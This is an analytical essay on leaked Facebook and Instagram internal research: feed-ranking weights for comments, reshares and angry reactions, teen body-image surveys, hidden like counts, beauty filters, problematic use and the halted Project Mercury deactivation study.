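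Political parties described the same incentive. In a report of 1 April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that the social media team of one Polish party had estimated that its posts went from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the new ranking. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, "but ultimately 'you use what works'". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had changed policy positions to do better on Facebook. The report is probably "Political Party Response to '18 Algorithmic Change", which Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues list in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* among the documents they published from Haugen's disclosures.

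These are politicians' statements about their own conduct, and blaming an American company is a convenient excuse for running a nasty campaign. The 80% figure is one team's estimate, and neither Metz nor Hagey and Horwitz mention a count of the party's posts before and after the change. But parties rarely volunteer that they have become more negative, and parties in several countries gave Facebook much the same explanation. Hagey and Horwitz also cite research by the company Constella Intelligence that found insults and threats on Spanish public pages about political and social debate rose by 43% in 15 months. This is weaker support because the period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have raised tempers under any formula.

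American Republicans had the opposite complaint. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, thought Facebook's talk of a healthier platform was cover for reducing conservatives' reach. In June 2018, he and other leading Republicans complained to Facebook executives, including Joel Kaplan. Facebook therefore had reason to expect accusations of bias if it changed the weights again.

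Facebook disputed that the formula had divided societies. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," its spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz, adding that some partisan divisions had grown for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. An internal Facebook memo, written in anticipation of press coverage, made the same argument. It noted that polarisation had fallen in several countries where many people used social media, and that research had driven the change to promote posts from friends, family and groups.

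Like the paper by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, this counts against calling Facebook the chief cause of polarisation. But Facebook's researchers had made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded publishers and parties for harshness.

The leaked documents also lend some support to the defence about friends and family. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful, and those posts were more trustworthy. But Hagey and Horwitz report that the extra weight given to comments and reshares outweighed these benefits.

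### Credit for activity further down the chain

The integrity staff worried about reshares because misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among them, as researchers wrote in internal memos. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of deep reshares, which are posts reshared to people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. He argued that Facebook often could not catch a harmful post before it went viral.

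His colleagues later focused on a part of the ranking system called downstream MSI, which gave a post extra credit for the comments and shares that the software predicted it would attract as people passed it along. Suppose a woman is equally likely to respond to a recipe and to a rumour about a vaccine, so each scores 0.5 for her own predicted response. The software predicts little further activity if she reshares the recipe, so it adds a downstream credit of 0.1. It predicts that the rumour would start arguments among people she has never met, so it adds 2. The rumour now scores 2.5 and the recipe 0.6, which puts the rumour far higher in her feed even though she is no more likely to respond to it.

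Early tests showed that reducing this credit for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for both categories in spring 2020. It was also making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other content. In a memo that April, she told colleagues that he didn't think Facebook could "go broad". She wrote that he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn’t launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This is her summary of his position, but she had little reason to distort it because she was writing for staff who had to act on it.

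The condition was hard to meet because the downstream credit existed to favour posts that would generate comments and reshares. Removing it would probably lower MSI even if every post that lost reach was harmful. The data scientist who left that December wanted teams to state how much engagement they would give up. By Stepanov's account, Zuckerberg would give up almost none for this change. He may have believed that lower MSI meant less worthwhile conversation, as the metric's name implied. But by then his own researchers had been reporting for more than a year that much of the activity MSI counted was not worthwhile.

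Limiting the change to civic and health posts caused another problem, because the software had to recognise such a post before it could treat it differently. An undated Facebook planning document proposed removing the downstream credit for shares from all content in countries at risk of violence. Its author explained that the classifier for civic posts missed too many of them in many of these countries. A false rumour about an election could therefore keep its extra reach if the classifier didn't identify it as political. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, also describes an experiment to reduce inflammatory content and misinformation in high-risk countries such as Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

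In August 2021, more than a year after Stepanov's meeting, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the company now felt the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. Meta later reduced the reach of news and politics much more broadly. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that reactions to posts by 40 news organisations fell by 78% over those years, with low-quality sources losing the most, while reactions to non-news pages rose. When Meta reversed the policy in 2025, reactions to news recovered, especially to low-quality news. The study cannot isolate the effect of the comment and share weights, but it suggests that Facebook's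 ranking choices strongly affected how many people saw low-quality news sources.

### The angry reaction, from five points to zero

Facebook had favoured emoji reactions before it adopted MSI. From 2017 it counted each one as five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji showed stronger feeling than tapping the like button. Facebook told the news site Mashable that year that it weighted reactions only "a little more than likes". Zuckerberg encouraged a user to express dislike with the angry emoji, although this would make the software show similar posts more often.

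One employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could lead to more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2018 Facebook lowered the weight of every reaction from five to four. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on political misinformation, toxic political posts, low-quality news and anti-vaccine content.

In April 2019, Facebook introduced a way to demote posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions, but Merrill and Oremus found no record of where it was used or what it achieved. Demotion also did little to the highest-scoring posts. A typical post scored a few hundred points, but a data scientist discovered in 2019 that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached as much as a billion. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered bad, but a post with a billion points would still have 500 million, enough to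 put it at the top of a feed.

That July, staff proposed a simpler remedy of counting some emoji as no more than a like, or not at all. A version from late 2019 would have kept love and sad at four points because they seemed safer. The plan depended on executives accepting that different emotions could have different values. Its worldwide expansion was cancelled at the last minute, and an employee wrote afterwards that "the voice of caution" had won.

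Some staff pointed out that anger is a basic human emotion and that posts which make people angry may be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments. This was a serious reason for caution, because penalising anger everywhere could hide evidence of a massacre along with a false rumour. But setting the angry emoji's weight to zero would only stop the software from treating anger as a reason to show a post to more people, without penalising the post.

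In 2020, after further research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, Facebook first cut all reactions to 1.5 points. In a proposal dated 31 July, staff then recommended setting the angry reaction to zero, after asking the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. Merrill and Oremus date the change to zero to September, while a staff post that Metz quotes scheduled it for about 1 October. Love and sad reactions rose to two points, and single-character comments, which had counted for as much as 15 likes, no longer counted.

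The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. According to one document, users were just as active as before. Merrill and Oremus give no sizes for these effects, and Facebook adjusted several weights at about the same time, so the change to the angry reaction's weight may not have caused all of them.

It is easier to explain why ignoring the angry emoji had no downside. Users clicked it about 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, those clicks came to about 3% of the points from likes, so Facebook could ignore them without losing much information about what people enjoyed. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former integrity worker warns that Facebook's internal culture of posting makes the leaked notes easy to misread, but a Facebook spokeswoman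 confirmed to Merrill and Oremus that the weight was still zero.

Facebook moved faster when MSI affected growth, which makes the delay look worse. In April 2018 it found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it used a mixture of MSI and more video. Adding video was less controversial than ranking emotions, which explains some of the difference in speed.

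Comments remained the largest part of the score. If a significant comment still earned 30 points in late 2020, the dog photo would score 390 under the new weights and the complaint about parents 1,260. The complaint would still outrank the photo by almost the same margin as before, even though its 40 angry reactions would earn nothing. Narayanan thinks the 2020 changes may even have backfired, because reducing the weight of reshares but keeping comments' weight high favoured posts designed to start an argument. He cites a former social media producer at Fox News who said the staff posted divisive content to get comments.

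## Instagram's research on teenagers, hidden likes and beauty filters, 2019–2021

Facebook used MSI to count what people did on the platform, but learned little from it about how they felt afterwards. Researchers at Instagram asked teenagers directly. They were especially interested in social comparison, or judging one's own worth against the looks, wealth or success of others. When Wells and colleagues made the research public in September 2021, they wrote in their headline that Facebook knew Instagram was "toxic" for teen girls. Facebook, describing the same slides, replied that on nearly every problem in its survey, more girls thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt.

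### The studies

The researchers presented their "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive" in October 2019. They had held two-hour focus groups in London and Los Angeles with 40 teenagers aged 13 to 17, then followed up with eight of them by video call. They recruited participants around themes including body image, low mood and loneliness, according to *Research on Instagram and teens*, a summary of the leaked studies by the campaign group Fairplay. One baseline group had no theme.

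They also surveyed teenagers online. The slides list 1,221 respondents in the United States and 1,282 in Britain, according to *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health* (Fitton, Read and Thompson, 2022). Facebook's head of research gave slightly higher numbers from the raw data, 1,296 and 1,309 (Raychoudhury, 2021, *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*).

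The disputed slide about body image comes from a different survey, on "hard life moments", which the researchers shared internally in November 2019. Each person answered yes or no to six randomly chosen questions about troubles in the past 30 days, such as loneliness or anxiety. Anyone who said yes then got follow-up questions about a single trouble, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse. This let the researchers cover many subjects without tiring people, but it left few answers on each.

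| Study | Participants | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Teen mental health, October 2019 | 40 teenagers in two cities; about 2,500 online | Focus groups, video calls, survey |
| Hard life moments, November 2019 | 22,410 users aged 13 and over in six countries | Survey with follow-up questions |
| Teen girls and body image, 2020 | 15 female users aged 13 to 21 in a focus group; 10 users in a diary study | Focus group, five-day diaries, interviews |
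| Like counts, celebrities and selfies, spring 2020 | About 100,000 people in nine countries, of whom 15,000 answered twice | Survey combined with data on what users saw |
| Appearance comparison, February 2021 | 50,590 people in ten countries | Survey |

The 2021 survey is the best guide to how common the problem was, because its percentages describe users in general, not only those who had already reported a problem. In it, 48% of teen girls said they often or always compared their appearance with other people's on Instagram, against 33% of all respondents. Among teen girls, 37% often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies or looks, against 26% of all respondents. But 23% of all respondents often or always saw posts that made them feel better. The researchers also found that 32% of teen girls felt bad about their appearance independently of Instagram.

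### One in three of which girls?

The most controversial slide had the headline "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The researchers had asked only girls who said they'd recently had a problem with body image. Of these, 22% said Instagram made it better, 45.5% said it made no difference, and the remaining third or so said it made it worse.

Suppose the researchers had surveyed 2,000 girls and half of them reported a body-image problem (an invented share).

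| Answer | Girls | Share of the 1,000 with a problem | Share of all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 325 | 32.5% | 16% |
| Better | 220 | 22% | 11% |
| No difference | 455 | 45.5% | 23% |
| Not asked | 1,000 | – | 50% |

"One in three" is correct for girls with a problem, but the figure for all girls is about one in six. Raychoudhury complained that the Journal had not made this explicit. That is a little harsh, since the article described the slide as summarising research about girls "who experience the issues", although the slide's own headline lacked that qualification.

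The sample is a bigger weakness. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, the slides as released with the company's own comments, reports that fewer than 150 teen girls across six countries answered about body image. Even with a random sample of 150, the margin of error on the 32.5% would be about 7.5 percentage points either way. The gap between "worse" and "better" was 10.5 points, with a margin of nearly 12, so chance alone could have produced it. The sample wasn't random, which adds uncertainty that these margins don't include.

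Facebook mainly argued that body image was an exception. On the other 11 issues on the slide, more of the affected girls answered "better" than "worse". Raychoudhury gave figures for several of them. The "worse" shares in the last two rows are calculated by subtracting the other answers from the total.

| Issue | Better | No difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
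| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |

Given these numbers, "toxic" is hard to defend as a description of Instagram's effect on teen girls in general. Wells and colleagues themselves reported the researchers' view that most teenagers could manage the effects of negative comparison. But a count of 11 issues against one doesn't settle the concern about body image, because a girl whose eating disorder gets worse isn't helped by another girl feeling less lonely. It's unsurprising that an app built around photographs of people would do worst on body image.

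Raychoudhury also pointed out that most girls with body-image problems thought Instagram made those problems better or made no difference. But a critic could group the large "no difference" share with the girls who said Instagram made things worse, and say just as accurately that 78% of these girls got no help from Instagram.

Some of her other figures are also generous to the company. She wrote that teenagers in the Deep Dive survey were "roughly 3 times" more likely to say Instagram made them feel better about their lives than worse. Her footnote shows that 346 American teenagers said better and 137 said worse, a ratio of about 2.5.

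### Sixteen teenagers

The Journal's article said that among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States traced those thoughts to Instagram. Facebook replied that the true figure was about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed.

The researchers asked teenagers to tick the feelings they'd had in the past month and say whether any had started on Instagram. In its notes on the slide, Facebook explained that the chart left out everyone who said none of their troubles had started there. This exclusion roughly doubled the percentages. The chart also left out teenagers who reported no troubles at all. Only 16 respondents in the two countries traced suicidal thoughts to Instagram.

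The following counts for Britain are invented, except for the total, but they fit the published percentages. Suppose 11 British teenagers traced their suicidal thoughts to Instagram.

| Compared with | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers with suicidal thoughts who traced at least one trouble to Instagram | 85 | 13% |
| All teenagers with suicidal thoughts | 170 | 6.5% |
| All British teenagers surveyed | 1,309 | 0.8% |

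If this reading of Facebook's note is right, the Journal's sentence described the middle row of the table but used the percentage from the top row. The figure would have been off by a factor of two, though the reporters took it from a slide with the same mistake.

Facebook's 1% is rounded up, since 16 out of 2,605 is 0.6%. It's the right figure for judging how common the experience was among the respondents. But about 22 million American teenagers opened Instagram each day, and 0.5% of them would be 110,000 people. That number isn't a reliable estimate, because it would rest on a few answers from users who had a current email address on file. A harm this severe can matter a great deal at 1%, and Facebook conceded that even one such case was too many.

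### Whether self-reports justify precaution

None of these surveys can establish that Instagram caused anything. A girl who answers that the app made her feel worse has to guess how she would have felt if she had never used it. The researchers also surveyed only Instagram users, so they couldn't compare them with teenagers who didn't use the app.

Mood affects the answers too. Teenagers who were dissatisfied with their lives viewed Instagram's effect on them more negatively, which fits the idea that the app harms vulnerable people. But they also viewed other parts of their lives more negatively, so depressed teenagers may blame Instagram for unhappiness it didn't cause.

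It is also unclear whether teenagers in the focus groups blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression "unprompted", as one slide states. The discussion guide told moderators to ask how social media could play a negative role in the life of someone with mental health struggles, and the teenagers may have blamed Instagram before or after that question.

Teenagers' answers could also understate harm or overstate benefits. A girl might not notice a slow decline in her confidence, or might credit Instagram with curing a sadness that would have passed anyway. In its notes, Facebook called the wording of some slide headlines "myopic" and warned repeatedly that the research did not measure cause. The same limitation applies to Raychoudhury's claim, based on answers from the same survey, that Instagram "helps many teens who are struggling".

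Outside researchers also found the evidence difficult to assess. Fitton and colleagues, who study how children use computers, could not judge the rigour of the Deep Dive from its slides. Some charts merged the answers to two questions with no explanation of how, and teenagers often had to choose from prewritten lists. They still found the slides useful, and noted that earlier studies also linked heavier social media use with poorer mental health. Jean Twenge, a psychologist who has published research on social media's harm to some children, told the Journal that the findings could be a turning point. Andrew Przybylski of the Oxford Internet Institute, whose studies found little correlation between social media use and depression, wanted companies to let independent scientists use their data.

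A deactivation experiment, in which a random group of people leaves the platform for a few weeks, is a better way to test whether the platform causes harm. But a company doesn't need that standard of proof to take precautions. The case for acting was fairly good by 2021. Studies with different methods kept pointing to the same problem in the same group of users, many of those users were children, and the possible harms included eating disorders. That is enough to justify cheap, reversible remedies and experiments to find out which of them work, though not every possible remedy.

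In a lawsuit against Meta, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) cites internal research that identified 52 sensitive topics associated with more negative comparison of appearance. The researchers estimated that most teen girls experienced such comparison once these topics made up about 11% to 13% of what they saw, and that roughly 70% of teen girls were seeing more than that. Girls who already worry about their looks may seek out such posts, so the correlation doesn't establish that the posts cause the comparison. An A/B test that showed some users fewer of them could have determined whether they do. The state alleges that Meta never changed its recommendations to show fewer such posts, but it makes that claim "upon information and belief", without quoting a document.

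In March 2021 researchers recommended showing users less celebrity content about fashion, beauty and relationships, and more from close friends. An employee replied on the internal message board that teenagers surely came to Instagram to see the lives of the "very photogenic" top 0.1%. If he was right, the change would remove some of what people liked most about the app.

### Project Daisy

In a pilot called Project Daisy, Instagram tested hiding one possible cause of comparison, the number of likes under each post. Teenagers had told focus groups that these counts made them anxious. One version, "Pure Daisy", hid the counts on everyone's posts except the user's own. The other, "Popular Daisy", left them visible on posts from certain accounts with large followings.

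Accounts of the result seem to conflict. In 2020 employees showed Zuckerberg a slide that read, "We didn’t observe movements in overall well-being measures." But according to the Massachusetts complaint, both versions reduced negative social comparison, Pure Daisy reduced it more, and the effect grew over time. Researchers recommended launching it in October 2020. According to one document, it was among the clearest things Instagram could do to improve social comparison and wellbeing.

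Both accounts are probably accurate. According to Fairplay's summary, the leaked study of like counts found that Daisy cut negative social comparison by about 2%. At that rate, hiding likes would have spared about 20 of every 1,000 people who were comparing themselves unfavourably with others. In a very large test, an effect that small can be statistically significant and still not show up in a broad measure of wellbeing.

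Meta later said that Daisy had been less effective than it hoped. Massachusetts treats that statement as false, which goes too far given an effect of 2%. The state has a stronger case when it quotes documents showing that staff also weighed time spent on the app, long-term retention and "non-trivial revenue impacts". The small benefit might have been enough to justify the change if it had cost the company nothing. Late in 2020 Meta withdrew funding from the team that had run the project.

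Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had already talked on television about hiding likes, and one employee thought he had "all but promised" it. In May 2021 Facebook and Instagram launched Daisy as a setting that users could turn on. Executives discussing how to present the findings to Zuckerberg had written that the press and parents would take a launch as a strong sign that Instagram cared about its users.

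Making hidden like counts optional removed most of the feature's small effect. According to an internal document from August 2021, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Staff had predicted this, and researchers had warned that an optional version was very unlikely to reduce social comparison.

But the second percentage also supports Meta's case. If 35% left the counts hidden, 65% turned them back on, so most people evidently wanted to see them. Hiding counts by default would still have let everyone choose, and it would have reached far more users than the option did. The executives who expected good publicity from hiding likes knew that it did not change much about how people felt, and Mosseri, to his credit, acknowledged this publicly at the launch.

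### The surgery-style filters

Instagram's filters can alter a face in a photo or video, for example by adding sunglasses or imitating cosmetic surgery. By late 2019 the company had temporarily banned the filters that imitated surgery, and staff were debating whether to make the ban permanent. Much of what the public knows about the debate comes from lawsuits. One that reached a jury in Los Angeles in February 2026 was brought by a woman who started using Instagram at nine and blames it for her depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

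In November 2019, Margaret Gould Stewart, the vice president of product design, asked senior colleagues to support a policy against filters that mimicked plastic surgery. According to the Massachusetts complaint, everyone who replied supported it until Andrew Bosworth, another executive, said Zuckerberg might want to review it. Zuckerberg had questioned whether the filters did real harm.

In emails shown at the trial, the policy, communications and wellbeing teams wanted to keep the filter ban while they gathered more data on harm to teen girls (The Business Times, *Instagram's top executive grilled over safety decisions at trial*, 2026). Mosseri and Zuckerberg preferred to lift it and remove the filters from Instagram's recommendations. The emails described this option as carrying "a notable well-being risk" but affecting growth less. Nick Clegg, then vice president of global affairs, warned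 that people would "rightly" accuse the company of putting growth over responsibility.

In the earlier disputes over News Feed, Joel Kaplan, the head of public policy, had complained of paternalism. Instagram's head of policy, Karina Newton, took the opposite side over beauty filters, arguing that worries about being paternalistic undermined "the seriousness of the subject" when the filters were overwhelmingly popular with teen girls.

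Staff prepared a document for a meeting with Zuckerberg on 2 April 2020. According to the state, staff wrote in it that the company had consulted 21 independent experts, who generally agreed that the filters raised mental health concerns, especially for girls and young people. At trial, the plaintiff's lawyer put the number of experts at 18 and said all of them had raised concerns (Education Week, 2026). The memos also included a reminder to executives that academic researchers had associated Facebook and Instagram use with body-image problems, Fortune (2023) reported from the complaint.

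The meeting never took place. On 1 April Zuckerberg rejected the ban by email. He wrote that demand for the filters was clear and that he had seen "no data" suggesting harm. Stewart told him she would support his decision but did not think it was right, given the risks.

Massachusetts calls Zuckerberg's claim about data false. The state's description of the document suggests a more charitable reading, because expert opinion and associations with general use don't measure what these filters do to people. But in that case, it was sensible for the teams to propose keeping the existing ban until they had such measurements. Zuckerberg's decision instead required the people who feared harm to prove it, and exposed teenagers to the filters in the meantime. Some evidence came the following January, when researchers wrote that sharing or viewing filtered selfies in Instagram's stories made people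 feel worse.

Zuckerberg defended the outcome in court as a matter of free expression. He told the court that Meta allowed the filters but that "we shouldn't create them ourselves or recommend them", according to CBS News. He considered a complete ban too paternalistic, according to *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?* (Hinchliffe, 2026). Mosseri testified that he agreed with the final decision to prohibit filters that promoted plastic surgery. The two accounts are consistent if Meta banned filters that advertised surgery and allowed those that only produced a similar look. Massachusetts alleges that filters mimicking surgery were still available to young users in October 2023.

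The free-expression argument is reasonable for adults, who are free to wear make-up and edit their photos, but it is weaker for 13-year-olds. The company could have kept the ban only for minors, though this would have worked imperfectly because its staff believed that more than half of teenagers lied about their age.

Refusing to recommend the filters still restricted access to them, since a user would have to look for one or find it through someone else's post. But girls already unhappy with their faces might be the most likely to look.

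### What executives told Congress and reporters

While this research circulated inside the company, executives described the effects on teenagers more favourably in public. When asked about children and mental health at a House hearing in March 2021, Zuckerberg said research showed that using social apps to connect with others could have "positive mental-health benefits". Asked whether the company had studied its effects on children, he said he believed it had.

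His statement was literally true, and many teenagers in the surveys would have agreed with it. But he left out the findings on body image, although a presentation given to him in 2020 had cited the research. According to the Washington State Attorney General, his own head of research had also written to him in April 2019 that there was increasing scientific evidence that Facebook's average net effect on wellbeing was "slightly negative". That email concerned Facebook and people in general, so it doesn't contradict what he said about the benefits of connecting with others, but a member of Congress who had read it would probably have asked him a different follow-up question.

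Mosseri told reporters in May that the research he'd seen suggested the effect on teenagers' wellbeing was probably "quite small". This is defensible as a claim about the average effect, and Facebook executives liked to cite studies from the Oxford Internet Institute that support it. But the average effect can be close to zero while a minority suffers badly. Mosseri made this point himself in the Journal's article that September, saying that some of the problems might not be widespread but that their impact on people "may be huge".

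The company's reply to the Senate is harder to defend. In August, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked Zuckerberg to release the internal research on young people's mental health. Facebook sent six pages that included none of its studies. It wrote that it knew of no consensus on how much screen time was too much, which did not answer the request for documents. It also wrote that it kept its research confidential to encourage frank discussion among staff.

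This concern about frankness has some merit, because researchers may write more cautiously if they expect to read their slides in a newspaper. But Facebook could have given the senators a summary of the findings without handing over the slides. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who has campaigned on the subject, had a similar experience when Mosseri and his staff briefed him at headquarters in January 2020. He found their efforts against bullying sincere, but said nobody suggested to him that they had internal research showing a problem.

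Facebook gave Congress the two main sets of slides on 29 September 2021, the day before its head of safety was due to testify. Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health* reports that by then the company had also paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13. The next month Mosseri wrote to a colleague that he was "really worried about" the company's plans for wellbeing, because they had talked about it for a long time and made little progress.

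## Studies of heavy use, time away from Facebook and bad experiences

While Instagram's researchers were asking teenagers about their looks, colleagues at Facebook were studying people who felt unable to stop using the app. The Wall Street Journal reported on the Facebook research in November 2021. The Week's *Facebook negatively impacts sleep, work, relationships for about 1 in 8 users* repeats the main estimate, that about 12.5% of users had a compulsive habit that harmed their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. That is more than 360 million of Facebook's 2.9 billion users. The share was about 10% in the United States and about 25% in India and the Philippines.

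### Who counted as a problematic user

The researchers called this habit "problematic use", and their estimate of how many people had it depended heavily on how they asked. They had run an earlier survey in May 2018, which Facebook let them publish. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (Cheng, Burke and Davis, 2019) put the share of American users with problematic use at 3.1%.

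The later survey remained internal until the leak. More details appeared in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that American school districts filed in a lawsuit against Meta. The districts quote internal documents throughout, but their lawyers chose the passages, and their conclusions are allegations.

| | May 2018 survey | 2019 survey |
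|---|---|---|
| People | 20,505 users in the United States | 42,000 people in several countries |
| Harm | Serious harm to sleep, relationships, work or school, or a "very negative" effect on life | Harm to sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity, "very often" or "all the time" |
| Control | "Very little or no control" over time spent, or great worry about missing posts | Lack of control or feelings of guilt, "very often" or "all the time" |
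| Share affected | 3.1% | 12.5% |

Each survey counted users as problematic only if they reported both harm and a problem with control. Suppose a woman very often loses sleep over Facebook and very often feels guilty about it, but says she has "some control" over her time there and isn't worried about missing posts. She would count as a problematic user in the 2019 survey but not in the 2018 one. The American estimate rose from 3.1% to about 10%, probably much more because of the new questions than because of any change in behavior.

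Cheng and colleagues called their 3.1% an upper bound, because stricter academic definitions require harm in several parts of life. The districts call that claim false, quoting an email to Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, that gave the prevalence of problematic use as "55% mild, 3.1% severe". "False" is too strong, since the paper explains which definitions it was comparing itself with. The mild category also probably includes many people whose only problem was an occasional late night. But someone who read only the paper's introduction could have concluded that at most 3.1% of American users had a problem. In 2019 the company also produced an estimate about three times as high, which it did not publish.

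When lawyers asked Zuckerberg about the lower number in a deposition, he said, "3 percent of billions of people is a lot of people."

For the published paper, the researchers matched survey answers with four weeks of activity logs and compared problematic users with similar people who reported no problem. The problematic users only partly fit the usual picture of a person scrolling for hours. They spent 21.6% more time on Facebook, but a smaller proportion of it in News Feed, and they sent 62.7% more messages. They also rated their time on the site as 9.1% more valuable, even though they had just said it was damaging their sleep or relationships. People under 25 were almost twice as likely as others to report problematic use, and people who had recently gone through a breakup were 2.4 times as likely.

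These findings don't show that Facebook caused the problems. A breakup, for example, can both keep someone awake at night and lead them to look at their ex's profile. The survey could also have missed some of the worst cases, because only people with an active account could answer it, and problematic users were 2.6 times as likely to have deactivated theirs in the previous month.

Cheng and colleagues avoided the word "addiction" because there were no agreed criteria for diagnosing it. The Journal's documents contained a similar caution. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *1 in 8 of Facebook users report engaging in 'problematic use'*, the researchers did not think the behaviour affected the brain as gambling or drugs do. Staff also had another motive for avoiding the word. When one employee asked in an internal exchange whether to call it addiction, the answer was "we would never want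 to say that!"

### What Facebook did about it

The paper recommended gentler ways to take a break than deactivating an account, such as turning off notifications at bedtime, and suggested different settings for younger users. In 2018 Facebook had launched tools, informed by the research, that showed people how much time they spent, reminded them to stop after a chosen time, and let them mute notifications. ETCentric's *Research Highlights Effects of Social Media on Mental Health*, citing the Journal's article, reports that the company adopted some staff proposals to encourage breaks and reduce notifications.

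The tools were sensible, but they relied on self-control, which these users said they lacked. In late 2019 a researcher interviewed 24 problematic users and reported that "none had found a full solution". Most had at some point deleted the app or deactivated their accounts. The sample is too small to represent a billion people, but interviews are a reasonable way to learn why a reminder fails.

Facebook closed its user wellbeing team in late 2019, according to Mobile Marketing Reads, which cites the Journal. The closure removed the group responsible for proposing remedies, but other staff kept studying the problem. In December 2020, a senior data scientist with a doctorate in neuroscience wrote that some users were clearly addicted, and worried that "driving sessions incentivizes us to make our product more addictive". He compared the feed's unpredictable rewards to a slot machine. His concern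 applies to any company that sets targets for visits, because visits that users regret count toward the target like any others.

In 2023 Meta's researchers began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year. In early results, 28% reported difficulty controlling their use of social media. One employee asked colleagues not to give the study a catchy acronym, because that would make it sound more interesting "when/if it leaks".

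Onmanorama (2021) reported that Meta had accused the Journal of choosing selectively from the company's documents. The accusation is fair with regard to the 2018 survey, because Facebook had published it, and few companies publish an estimate of how many customers their product harms. It is weaker with regard to the 12.5% figure, which the public could learn only from a leak.

### Project Mercury

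Comparisons between heavy and light users can't establish cause, and Our World in Data's *Are Facebook and other social media platforms bad for our well-being?* (2019) warned that they can contradict each other depending on how an analyst analyzes the data. In late 2019, Facebook's researchers instead designed an experiment, which they called Project Mercury.

Facebook's researchers planned to ask a randomly chosen group to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while a second group carried on as usual. Working with the survey firm Nielsen, they would then use surveys, Facebook's own logs and data from participants' phones to compare the groups' wellbeing, news consumption, political polarisation and daily social life. One document described the design as "of much higher quality" than the outside research.

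In a pilot before the full study, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal slides from September 2020 that the districts quote. The quoted sentence doesn't give the size of these effects.

Meta then stopped the project. When the filings became public in November 2025, The National's *Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) reported that the company had internally blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about itself. By this explanation, participants expected to feel better without Facebook because they had read that it was bad for them.

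Some people at Meta doubted this. Nick Clegg, the policy executive, asked whether the company could really claim that the effect was "all due to media conditioning/perception". A staff member wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that if Meta withheld bad results and they leaked, it would look like the tobacco companies that hid what they knew about cigarettes.

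Meta's spokesman Andy Stone defended the decision, saying the study ended because the researchers' efforts to overcome expectation effects had failed. In a statement quoted by Legal Reader, he said they had designed the study to overcome these effects and had started with a pilot to see whether their efforts would work. "Unfortunately, they did not," he wrote.

The objection is valid because people who give up Facebook know they have done so. In a placebo-controlled drug trial, patients don't know which treatment they are getting, so both groups have the same expectations. Suppose the people who left Facebook rate their mood at 6.5 out of 10 and the people who stayed rate theirs at 6.2. Random assignment rules out a difference in personality, but the 0.3-point gap could still come partly from what the people who left believed about Facebook.

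But researchers can reduce the problem by asking everyone beforehand what they expect a break to do, then checking whether people who think Facebook is harmless improve as well. They can also give more weight to outcomes that beliefs are less likely to change, such as what time someone puts their phone down, and the Mercury team had already planned to collect phone data. The failed pilot was a good reason to redesign the study but not to keep the result private, particularly as Clegg had seen that expectations might explain only part of it.

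Meta also applied the objection inconsistently. A year later, its reply to the Journal's articles about Instagram relied on teenagers' own statements that the app had helped them with loneliness and sadness, although expectations could have influenced those answers too.

Academic experiments have also found small improvements. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Participants' self-reported wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 54th. They also became less polarised on political issues and knew less about the news. An internal Facebook study from December 2020 gave reasons to worry about users' self-control, including an experiment in which a one-month break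 had a similar result.

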